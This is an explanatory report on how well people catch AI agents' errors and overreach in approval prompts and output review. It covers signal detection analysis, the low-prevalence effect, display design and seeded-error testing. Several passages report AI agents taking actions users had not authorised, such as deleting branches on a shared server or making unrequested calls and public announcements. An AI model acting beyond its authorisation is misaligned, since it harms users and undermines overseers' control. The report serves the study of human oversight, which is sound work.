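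In the top row, the testers refuse dangerous and harmless commands equally often, so they can't tell them apart. In the bottom row, they tell the commands apart about as well as the two example reviewers at the start of this report, but refuse only when very sure. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts in real use, but that figure comes from different people, and some of those rejections must have been correct.

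In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, compared with 11% in the later test. Anthropic warned then that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review changes to such systems themselves. The 13.6% describes how these testers treated prompts, so it doesn't show what a careful reviewer could do.

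Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may give their agents riskier work.

All the testers saw the same kind of prompt, so the experiment can't show how much of their failure came from the display or how much a better prompt would have raised the catch rate.

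### Prompts with more context

Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval prompt, dividing 80 volunteers equally among them. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest version briefly described the action. The second gave its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but also combined them into a statement of the action's consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

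The catch and false-alarm rates below come from the published counts, and d′ and c from those rates.

| Display | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

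The catch rate was 31 percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the simplest. About 12 points of this came from a greater readiness to refuse and the other 19 from better discrimination, since at the simplest display's d′, a false-alarm rate of 14.2% would correspond to a catch rate of about 57%. Missing context therefore causes reviewers to miss errors, at least for violations that depend on earlier steps or on the user's instructions.

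Most of the gain came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the last two displays differed by 7.9 points in favour of the statement, but the interval ran from 19.7 points in favour to 3.8 against. With each of these displays, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. All the consequence statements were correct, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one is wrong.

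The fullest display took twice as long to read as the simplest. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. A user who gets that many a day is unlikely to read them all as closely as the volunteers did, who made only 12 decisions each and had no chance to tire of the task.

None of these experiments compared approvals on phones with approvals on larger screens. Phones have the legibility limits described earlier, and a person who answers a prompt away from their desk may also have no easy way to open the files it concerns, so context missing from the prompt could matter more on a phone.

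### Repetition, rarity and low stakes

Reviewers using even the simplest of Hossain and colleagues' displays caught 45% of violations, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different actions and different people, so the gap has no single explanation. But half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' study were violations, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

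Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring. It fits the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions. But habituation during the sessions can't explain the whole failure, because testers who met the dangerous command early still missed it 83% of the time. They may have brought the habit from their everyday work. Another possible cause of the fall is that fifty harmless prompts in a row are good evidence that dangerous ones are rare, and people miss things more often when they believe them to be rare.

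Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 in the experiment described earlier, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

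*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift in criterion, Hedges' g = −1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change significantly (g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in criterion, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An approved command that runs without trouble may act as this kind of feedback.

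Becoming less willing to refuse can be a sensible response to rarity. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to refuse when the evidence favours danger over harmlessness by more than this ratio:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a miss)

p is the share of actions that are dangerous. If p is 1% and a miss is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the ratio is 9.9. A reviewer with the d′ of 1.26 from the simplest display would do best with a catch rate of about 12% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. That catch rate is close to the testers' 13.6%, and it assumes no lapse of attention. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the same reviewer would do best with a catch rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. These weightings are invented, but they show how a poor display, rare danger and low stakes could together produce results like Anthropic's.

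Research suggests that attention and haste matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that people often notice a rare target just after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 people to find tools among other objects and let half of them change their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, these corrections cut misses from 27% to 10%.

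Fleck and Mitroff's participants usually answered in under three seconds, so their result applies best to people who approve at a glance. It suggests that giving people a few seconds to cancel an approved command might prevent some harm. Making people wait before they answer is a different remedy, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list it among several that failed to remove the effect. Their own experiments mixed in extra displays with known targets and told people afterwards where the target was. People then caught more of the ordinary rare targets, but only those that resembled the known ones.

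Higher stakes help people find rare targets in laboratory searches. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same for intrinsic motivation. Yet many developers with real projects at stake still approve actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and some respondents may have protected themselves in other ways, but concern about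 harm evidently doesn't ensure that people read each prompt carefully.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A single experiment could vary all four suspected causes independently. Participants would see either a command alone or a command with its consequence. Dangerous actions would make up either 50% or 2% of the prompts, and the dangerous action being scored would come, at random, after either five or 100 prompts. Half of the participants would lose part of their pay for approving a dangerous action. The researchers would also record every refusal of a harmless action, a measure Anthropic's report omits.

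If missing context is the main problem, the fuller prompt should raise d′ even among people who have seen few prompts. If the main problem is that danger is rare, people should refuse fewer actions, both safe and dangerous, when danger is rare, with little change in d′. Higher stakes should make them refuse more of both. Habituation should lower the catch rate after 100 prompts even when half were dangerous, because people who have seen that many dangerous actions have no reason to think danger is rare.

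If reviewers approved some prompts without reading them, the calculated d′ would fall, as it would with a worse display. Suppose people with the fullest of Hossain and colleagues' displays approved half of the prompts unread. Their catch rate would fall from 75.8% to 37.9%, their false-alarm rate from 14.2% to 7.1%, and their d′ from 1.77 to about 1.16. Response times or eye tracking would help to distinguish unread prompts from a worse display.

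The experiment would need many people, since each person provides only one answer that counts. But in a balanced design, every participant contributes to all four comparisons. With 1,053 people, as in Anthropic's test, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to about 21% for each cause.

### Approving plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Plans are probably better to show than single actions because they are written in ordinary language, they place each step beside its purpose, and the user can compare them with a request made moments before. There are also far fewer plans than actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans and previews of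 file edits among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve.

But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one. A developer who wants a different software library will reject a sound plan, but few people care which exact command lists a folder's contents. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Such corrections are a useful part of oversight, but they don't show that people catch more errors in plans. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users accepted. To find out, researchers could put the same error in a plan for some people and in an action prompt for others, and count false alarms in both groups.

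A plan may also be too general to reveal the dangerous step. In one of the incidents Anthropic based its examples on, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. A plan with the same phrase would have looked fine to someone thinking of the copies on their own computer.

Users can also decide in advance by setting standing rules, which should leave fewer prompts to read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks.

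| How people gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approved only what an AI model referred to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules for four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so they made up seven of ten prompts instead of seven of 18, but people did not block more of them. This is some evidence that repetition and rarity are not the main reasons people fail to block such actions, though 18 prompts are few and seven in 18 is not rare.

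The rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who were prompted for every action. The comparison is not quite fair, because people with rules saw prompts only for the types of action they had set to "ask".

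Personal preference also complicates these figures. Among the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Many who allowed the call may have read the prompt and welcomed the help.

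## Whether findings from medical images apply to AI outputs

Radiologists look for signs of disease, whereas a reviewer of AI work may be looking for a wrong total or an invented source. The case for applying the medical findings to AI outputs has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Display conditions change catch rates in medical images.
2. They do so through general limits of vision, attention and coverage.
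3. People who review AI work meet the same limits.
4. People can recognise many AI errors once they see them.
5. Better displays would therefore raise catch rates for AI errors.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that is not on the list, which is that current displays keep reviewers from seeing some of the relevant evidence clearly. If reviewers can already see all of it clearly, a clearer screen will not help them.

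### Small effects in trained readers

Many experiments on resolution and image size found no significant difference in radiologists' accuracy, which counts against the first premise. Some were too small to rule out a useful difference, and most compared displays on which the target was already large and sharp enough to see, so they show only that improving an adequate display does little for accuracy.

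Display changes that give the reader more evidence have a better record. In a flat mammogram, two strands of tissue that cross at different depths can look like a single star-shaped growth. Stereoscopic mammography shows each eye a slightly different X-ray, so the reader can see which strand is in front. Wolfe cites a clinical trial in which stereoscopic mammograms had measurable advantages over flat ones. Because the method needs a second X-ray, the trial supports giving readers more evidence rather than just sharpening what they already have.

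The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A display changes the share of errors reviewers catch when it affects whether they can see the evidence at all, or see it large enough to make out. An office should expect little benefit from replacing good monitors with medical ones, but an office whose reviewers read shrunken screenshots on phones could gain a good deal by changing that.

### Trained readers and everyone else

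People without radiology training show patterns of misses similar to those of radiologists, which suggests that the misses don't come only from habits peculiar to the profession. For example, students and radiologists both missed small specks in stacks of images that they could find in single slices.

*Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images* (Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues, 2021) tested people even further from medicine. The analysis covered 417 people, recruited online, who were asked to mark every object of a given type, such as helicopters or swimming pools, in satellite pictures. They found 68% of the targets, and 34% of the objects they marked were wrong. On 6% of trials they marked nothing, although every picture contained at least one target. They did better with larger targets, and a second experiment found that the clarity of the target also predicted accuracy.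 The researchers did not resize the targets, so small ones may have been harder for other reasons too, but the result agrees with the medical findings.

Radiologists are trained to search for definite targets, such as nodules, while people reviewing AI output often have to notice errors without knowing what kind to expect. The useful field of view depends on the target, so measurements made with known targets probably overstate how much a person reviewing AI output can notice in one glance.

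### Spotting AI-generated pictures

AI-generated pictures are more like X-rays than text is, because people search them by eye, as radiologists search X-rays. But most viewers have no training, and the flaws can be of almost any kind.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on viewing time. Visitors to a public website judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated. The main phase collected about 540,000 judgements of 149 photographs and 450 generated pictures. The researchers had picked the generated pictures from over 3,000, choosing ones that did not look obviously artificial. After a visitor's first five pictures, the website chose the viewing time at random.

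| Viewing time | AI pictures correctly identified | AI pictures on which viewers did no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

Viewers' accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 72% after one second to 77% after five, and then levelled off, so they had not simply become readier to say "AI". Those rates give a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.2 after one second and 1.7 after 20. Since the viewing times were random, the extra time must have caused the improvement.

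Viewers make only about four fixations in one second, so the early misses are likely due in part to how little of the picture they can inspect. The types of flaw fit this explanation. Kamali and colleagues labelled the flaws in 218 of the harder pictures. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% for pictures with functional flaws, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, and by 11% for those with distorted bodies or an artificial style. Functional flaws often lie away from the main subject, where a brief glance is unlikely to land. But viewers also had more time to think, and without eye tracking the experiment can't show whether that or seeing more of the picture improved their accuracy.

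Viewers also seem to have looked for the flaws they had heard about. They mentioned distorted anatomy in 61% of their comments and functional flaws in 21%, although functional flaws appeared in slightly more of the labelled pictures (59%) than distorted anatomy did (51%). Viewers' judgements were correct 84% of the time for a picture in which three students had malformed fingers, but only 54% of the time for one with a lopsided tennis racket and a garbled shirt pattern.

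The experiment is limited as evidence about review because visitors only had to say whether an AI model had made the picture, not find its errors. A visitor can answer "AI" because the skin looks too glossy, without noticing the sixth finger. An illustrator reviewing the picture may already know that it is generated, but still has to find the finger.

Evidence on screen size is weaker, because people chose their own device. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each judged ten real and ten generated portraits. Those who used a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those who used a phone. The published averages imply that computer users did better on both kinds of portrait. They caught 87% of the generated portraits and wrongly flagged about 11% of the real ones, while phone users caught 84% and wrongly flagged about 15%.

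The screen may not be the reason. A portrait that fills the width of a 6.5 cm phone held 30 cm away spans about 12 degrees. The same 512-pixel portrait at full size on the 60 cm monitor described earlier spans about 15 degrees, so it may have looked only a little smaller on the phone. Phone users may have been more distracted or differed from computer users in other ways. Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers. This could mean that small screens are harder for older eyes, or that the few older people who took part on a computer were unusually comfortable with technology.

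The evidence on resolution comes mainly from tests of software. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) found that most of the programs tested were worse at identifying generated medical images at 32 by 32 pixels than at higher resolutions, because small images hide many flaws. Kamali and colleagues cite similar drops in performance for cropped or compressed images. People don't use the same clues as software, but neither can find a detail that compression has removed.

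None of these accuracy figures applies to AI pictures in general. Kim and Kim's participants averaged 85%, while those in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) averaged 54% on portraits and needed more than ten seconds to do meaningfully better than chance. The two studies differed in their generators, participants and choice of pictures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which detection dropped substantially for pictures from more advanced models. As generators improve, fewer errors will be visible at any size, and a larger picture will help less.

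### Reading text on different screens

The third premise is harder to support for text and code. Readers mostly follow the words in order, predict what comes next and reason about the meaning, which is unlike searching a lung image for a small spot. But they still take in text through fixations and can't check a line they have skipped. Proofreading experiments show how much the display affects readers.

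*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviewed 26 experiments that compared proofreading on screen with proofreading on paper. Of the 25 that measured accuracy, 15 found no significant difference and five found that people were more accurate on paper. Four found an advantage for paper in only some comparisons, and one found an advantage for screens, but only over badly printed paper with distorted letters. Most of the experiments had around 20 participants per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. In experiments before 2000, people tended to proofread more slowly on screen, but none of the later experiments found this, probably because screens had improved. The findings for medical monitors follow the same pattern.

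On a small screen, larger letters leave less text in view. In their review *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) describe experiments on both letter size and the amount of text in view. In the largest, by Piepenbrock and colleagues, 165 people had 50 seconds to find errors in each 250-word text, which was usually too little time to finish. They found more errors as the type size increased from 8 to 14 points, but they also read more words, so they may have found some of the extra errors because they got further through the text.

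Readers can make up for small type by taking more time. In another experiment in that review, 35 students searching for wrong words did about equally well at 10 and 12 points, but they read the smaller text more slowly. *Effects of display factors on Chinese proofreading performance and preferences* (2012) also found no significant difference between 10 and 14 points. A reviewer with a fixed deadline is therefore more likely to miss errors in small type than one who can take as long as needed.

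Showing less text at once can help readers find errors. In a study by Porte, 60 Spanish-speaking students checked English texts through a frame that showed four lines at a time. They found the most errors with 45 characters per line and the fewest with 75. Shortening the lines to 35 brought no further gain. In *Effects of Line Length, Line Spacing, and Line Number on Proofreading Performance*, Chan, Tsang and Ng (2014) found that the number of visible lines and the space between them both affected the detection rate in Chinese text. They recommend four lines at 1.5 spacing. People who scrolled more worked faster and found fewer errors, but this was a correlation, and hurried readers may scroll more.

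These experiments varied the features that distinguish small screens from large ones, but did not compare phones with monitors directly. They also used errors that readers could find within a few words. A narrow window that helps readers catch spelling errors could make it harder to notice that page 15 contradicts page 2.

The third premise is partly right. Legibility and coverage limit people reading text as well as radiologists, but a remedy that works for images, such as an overview, may help little with text.

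### Errors that look right

A display can show an error clearly without helping the reviewer recognize it as an error. For example, according to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people detect spelling mistakes more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, because they can spot a misspelling within one word but have to combine several words or sentences to find the others. Noise makes errors of meaning harder to detect but does not have this effect on spelling mistakes, which suggests that detecting errors of meaning takes more attention.

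The same display change can affect the detection of spelling mistakes and errors of meaning differently. Mouthaan and Vitello describe experiments by Halin and colleagues in which Swedish students proofread printed texts. Background speech made the students miss more errors of meaning in a familiar typeface but not in an unfamiliar one, perhaps because the unusual letters made them concentrate. The unfamiliar typeface also made spelling mistakes harder to find, so a test that counted only spelling mistakes would have shown the typeface's harm but not its benefit.

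Catching many AI errors requires knowledge that isn't in the output. A reader who doesn't know a drug's maximum dose can look at an incorrect dose for a minute without suspecting it. Longer viewing, larger type and reading all of the output don't help this reader, and a persuasive account of the AI's process can make the error even harder to catch.

A display can supply the missing knowledge, which is the best answer to this objection. If the maximum dose appears beside the prescribed one, the reader only has to compare two numbers. This makes the error visible, but the reader now depends on whoever chose the reference figure. Similarly, people reviewing Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts caught more violations when they could see the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps.

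Suppose that 60 of 100 errors are recognisable on sight and the other 40 need outside evidence, and that reviewers catch 50% of the first group and 10% of the second:

0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 34 caught

If a clearer display raises the catch rate for the first group of errors to 70%, reviewers catch 46 errors in total. They catch 50 if the display is no clearer but includes added evidence that raises the rate for the second group to 50%. These rates are invented, but they show why an organisation should find out which errors its AI makes before deciding what to improve. The conclusion that better displays raise catch rates holds for both groups only if "better" includes showing evidence from outside the AI's output.

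### Four errors compared

The table applies this to four errors that a reviewer might meet.

| Error | Display change that could help | Display change that would not help |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong digit in a table | The original figure beside the copied one | Larger type, if the digits are already legible |
| An extra finger in a picture | A larger image and more time to look | An account of how the AI made the picture |
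| A false citation | The cited source, open at the relevant passage | A clearer list of references |
| A sound-looking proof with a gap | The conditions for each step beside the step | A sharper or larger copy of the proof |

Suppose an AI model copies 4,812 from an invoice as 4,182. A misspelt word usually looks wrong, but 4,182 looks like any other number, so larger type helps only if the reviewer has something to compare it with, such as a total. If the invoice's total is 630 higher than the sum of the copied figures, there is an error, and swapped digits are a likely cause because 630 is divisible by 9. But if the AI model calculated the total from its own figures, the two will match despite the mistake. And if the invoice itself is wrong, showing it next to the copied figures will make the error look correct.

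**An extra finger** is the closest of the four to a medical target, since nearly everyone knows how many fingers to expect. In a group picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a finger might be 8 pixels wide. It would span about 6 arcminutes on the phone in the earlier example, and about 15 if the picture filled the height of the monitor. Showing the picture one region at a time could also help reviewers check every hand. But if the software first shrinks the picture to 128 pixels across, each finger becomes one pixel wide, and enlarging the picture won't restore the detail.

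A citation can be false because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. An invented reference can have plausible authors, a plausible title and correct punctuation, so reading it more carefully reveals little. The interface could search for the source and report when it finds nothing, though it might also miss a real but obscure source. If the source exists, the reviewer needs to see the cited passage and enough of the surrounding text to notice any qualification. An AI model that selects a single sentence to display may leave out the next one, which might say that the result applied only to mice.

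Suppose a proof goes from x² = xy to x = y. The step looks like routine cancelling, but it fails when x is 0, because y can then be any number. A display could put "requires x ≠ 0" beside the step, with a link to the line that establishes it, so that a missing link would reveal the gap. But a person or program first has to know that the step needs this condition. In advanced work, the missing condition may itself be hard to prove, whatever the layout. Proof-checking software can find the gap if the proof is written in a formal language it can read. The reviewer then has to check whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

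## Designing and testing a review interface

Six changes to a review interface have some support from the experiments on displays, though for most of them the evidence is indirect.

### Six design choices

Reviewers should be able to read everything they need on the device they use. The evidence for this is strong when text is near the smallest size the eye can read, but weak when text is much larger, and sharper or larger screens have rarely improved accuracy there. A reasonable minimum letter height is 15 arcminutes, three times the acuity limit, though the choice of that margin is a judgement. In the earlier example, letters in a full-width screenshot spanned 4.7 arcminutes on a phone. Enlarging the screenshot 3.2 times would reach the minimum but leave less than a third of its width in view, so the software should open it at the part relevant to the claim and let the reviewer move outwards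 from there.

Evidence for a claim should appear beside it. Of the six choices, this one has the best direct support from studies of AI agents. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught far more violations when the prompt included the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. But links from a checklist to the agent's log did not raise the catch rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' small comparison, possibly because the linked evidence came from the agent's own record. The interface should fetch the original invoice or web page when it can, instead of showing a passage the agent selected.

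An interface could also list the pages the reviewer has not yet opened, since people searching image stacks thought they had covered much more than they had. However, the nearest direct evidence, reported in *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024), is that earlier attempts to show searchers where they had already looked did not effectively reduce misses. A list of unopened pages is simpler than a map of eye movements and might work better, but it would need to be tested separately. The interface shouldn't label opened pages "checked", because a page can be on screen for ten seconds without anyone reading it.

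Every summary should link directly to the full detail, because a summary can omit the faulty step. People who had only a checklist of requirements often went back to the agent's log, which suggests that they wanted the detail but doesn't show that it helped them catch more errors. A link is still worth including because it is easy to add.

The display should also distinguish requirements that the agent failed to meet from those whose status is unknown. The support for this is weak, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface used different symbols for the two and did not raise the catch rate. It may help more to leave the checklist blank for the reviewer to complete. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for specific objects, such as a particular hammer, and for broad categories, such as any animal. They tended to miss more of the broad targets. Making them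 answer "present" or "absent" for every target reduced those misses but made searches much slower. Two less demanding remedies did not reduce the misses.

Reviewers should face fewer and larger decisions. Ortmann Lee (2026) argues in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* that developers approve without much thought both when an agent delivers one enormous code change and when it asks about every file. Ortmann Lee suggests that the agent present its assumptions and open questions early, then deliver the work in steps that a person can review. This is design advice, not a measured result, and reducing the number of prompts may not improve review by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 did not block more unrequested actions. Irreversible actions should still have their own prompts, since a plan may be too general to reveal them.

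Checking every item can also be a poor use of a reviewer's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many wrong grades either approach caught, and a reviewer who looks only at known weaknesses will not discover new ones.

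### What existing rules cover

Radiology has detailed rules for screens. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* recommends the following for displays used in diagnosis:

| Property | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Pixel pitch | About 0.200 mm, and no more than 0.215 mm |
| Maximum luminance | At least 350 cd/m², or 420 cd/m² for mammograms |
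| Room lighting | 25 to 75 lux |
| Screen diagonal | About 80% of the viewing distance |

The American College of Radiology considers zooming essential and recommends it over leaning closer to the screen. Its *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for Diagnostic Interpretation Displays* calls for measuring each screen's luminance every year and inspecting test patterns at least every three months. It discourages consumer monitors because they typically have no way to keep their brightness stable.

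These rules set conditions for viewing an image but do not specify a catch rate. The College warns that following them does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis, and it does not intend them as a legal standard of care. Copying the numbers would not be enough for AI review, because software can show a screenshot as an unreadable thumbnail even on a monitor that meets every one of them. A rule for AI review would be better if it specified the visual angle of the smallest important detail as it appears on the reviewer's screen.

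Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission check the displays and controls of power plants against *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, now in its fourth revision (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). They also review each plant's wider human factors programme. An older edition of a companion document, the Commission's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, lists twelve parts of that programme to review, including task analysis, staffing, training, validation of the design and monitoring of how people perform afterwards. Reviewing the whole programme is a better model for AI review than checking the display alone, because the right display depends on the errors that people have to find.

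Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act contains few specifications for technical design, according to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. A system's provider must choose the oversight measures, and the organisation using it must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

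Article 14 sets no minimum requirements for the display or the catch rate, and the radiology and nuclear rules concern other work. In a report from a 2025 seminar, Langer and colleagues say technical standards on oversight are needed, and standards bodies may supply them before the duties begin. A required catch rate would mean little by itself, because a provider could reach it by testing people on easy errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the seeded defects, depending on the task. A standard could instead require providers to test with an agreed set of errors and publish the results for each type, along with the false-alarm rate.

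### Testing with seeded errors

A team can't measure the catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Seeded errors solve this problem. A sound test has six steps:

1. Collect errors that the AI has really made and recreate them in otherwise sound items. Corrections and complaints are good sources, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed, so the team should also recheck a random sample of past work thoroughly.
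2. Have an expert examine every item, including the sound ones. If a "sound" item contains an error that the team overlooked, a reviewer who finds it will appear to have raised a false alarm.
3. Mix the seeded errors with sound items in roughly the proportion that occurs in real work, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.
4. Assign items and interfaces to reviewers at random, and balance the order in which they use the interfaces. Keep the instructions and time limits the same.
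5. Run the test on the devices that reviewers normally use, with their usual workload. Tell them that tests take place, but not which items are tests, and remove every seeded error before anyone relies on the output.
6. Record catches, false alarms and time. Record confidence too, because a display can make people surer of their wrong approvals without changing the number they make. Ask reviewers to point to the error, so that someone who rejects a faulty item for the wrong reason doesn't get credit for a catch.

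Teams that keep seeding errors after the test should vary them. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, practice on known targets helped only with similar targets, so reviewers who keep seeing the same seeded errors may get better at catching those without getting better at catching others.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose that reviewers catch 50% of errors with the old interface and a team wants to know whether a new one raises this to 65%. By the usual convention, the test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of seeded errors needed for each interface is approximately:

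n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² = 166

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the two catch rates would vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives about 170 errors per interface, or 340 in all. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 55%, would require about 1,560 errors per interface.

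Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared two interfaces, with 24 wrong outputs for each, and found no difference. A test of that size would detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught less than one time in five, so the result is weak evidence about whether the new design works.

The figure of 170 assumes that the results are independent, which they aren't when one careful reviewer judges many of the errors. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by:

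1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs 323 errors and 33 reviewers per interface instead of 170 and 17. Having every reviewer use both interfaces reduces these requirements, because differences between reviewers then largely cancel out.

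The test also needs a variety of errors. If 17 reviewers all judge the same ten errors, the team gets 170 results but learns about only ten errors, and another ten might be much harder to find.

Seeding errors at a realistic rate makes the test long. If one item in ten contains a seeded error, 340 errors require 3,400 items. Ten reviewers who each check 50 items a day would need about seven working days. At one in 100, they would need 68 days. Many teams will therefore have to use a higher error rate than in real work and say so when they report the results.

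### Duolingo's false cheating flags

Duolingo, a language-learning company, tested its own reviewers in this way. In its at-home English exam, an AI model looks for typing patterns that suggest a test taker is copying text. Human proctors then watch a recording of the session and accept or reject the AI's flag. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, added false flags to 170 past sessions in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found any cheating. The proctors reviewed these sessions among their ordinary cases without knowing about the experiment, and the test takers kept their scores.

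The proctors rejected only 50% of the false flags. According to Ortmann Lee, they consistently scored above 90% on the company's regular accuracy measures, which had evidently not revealed the problem.

Duolingo then changed its written guidelines. Irregular typing no longer counted as evidence, but the presence of an outside source did. Proctors could uphold a flag only if the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second study of another 170 sessions several months later, proctors rejected 71% of the false flags.

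They also rejected more of the genuine flags, meaning those that the AI had really raised (13%, up from 9%). Treating a rejected false flag as a catch and a rejected genuine flag as a false alarm gives:

| Guidelines | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Revised | 71% | 13% | 1.68 | 0.29 |

If d′ had not changed, a false-alarm rate of 13% would correspond to a catch rate of about 58%. By this estimate, eight or nine points of the 21-point gain came from a greater readiness to reject flags, and the other 12 or so came from better discrimination. A team that had counted only the false flags would have credited the whole gain to better discrimination.

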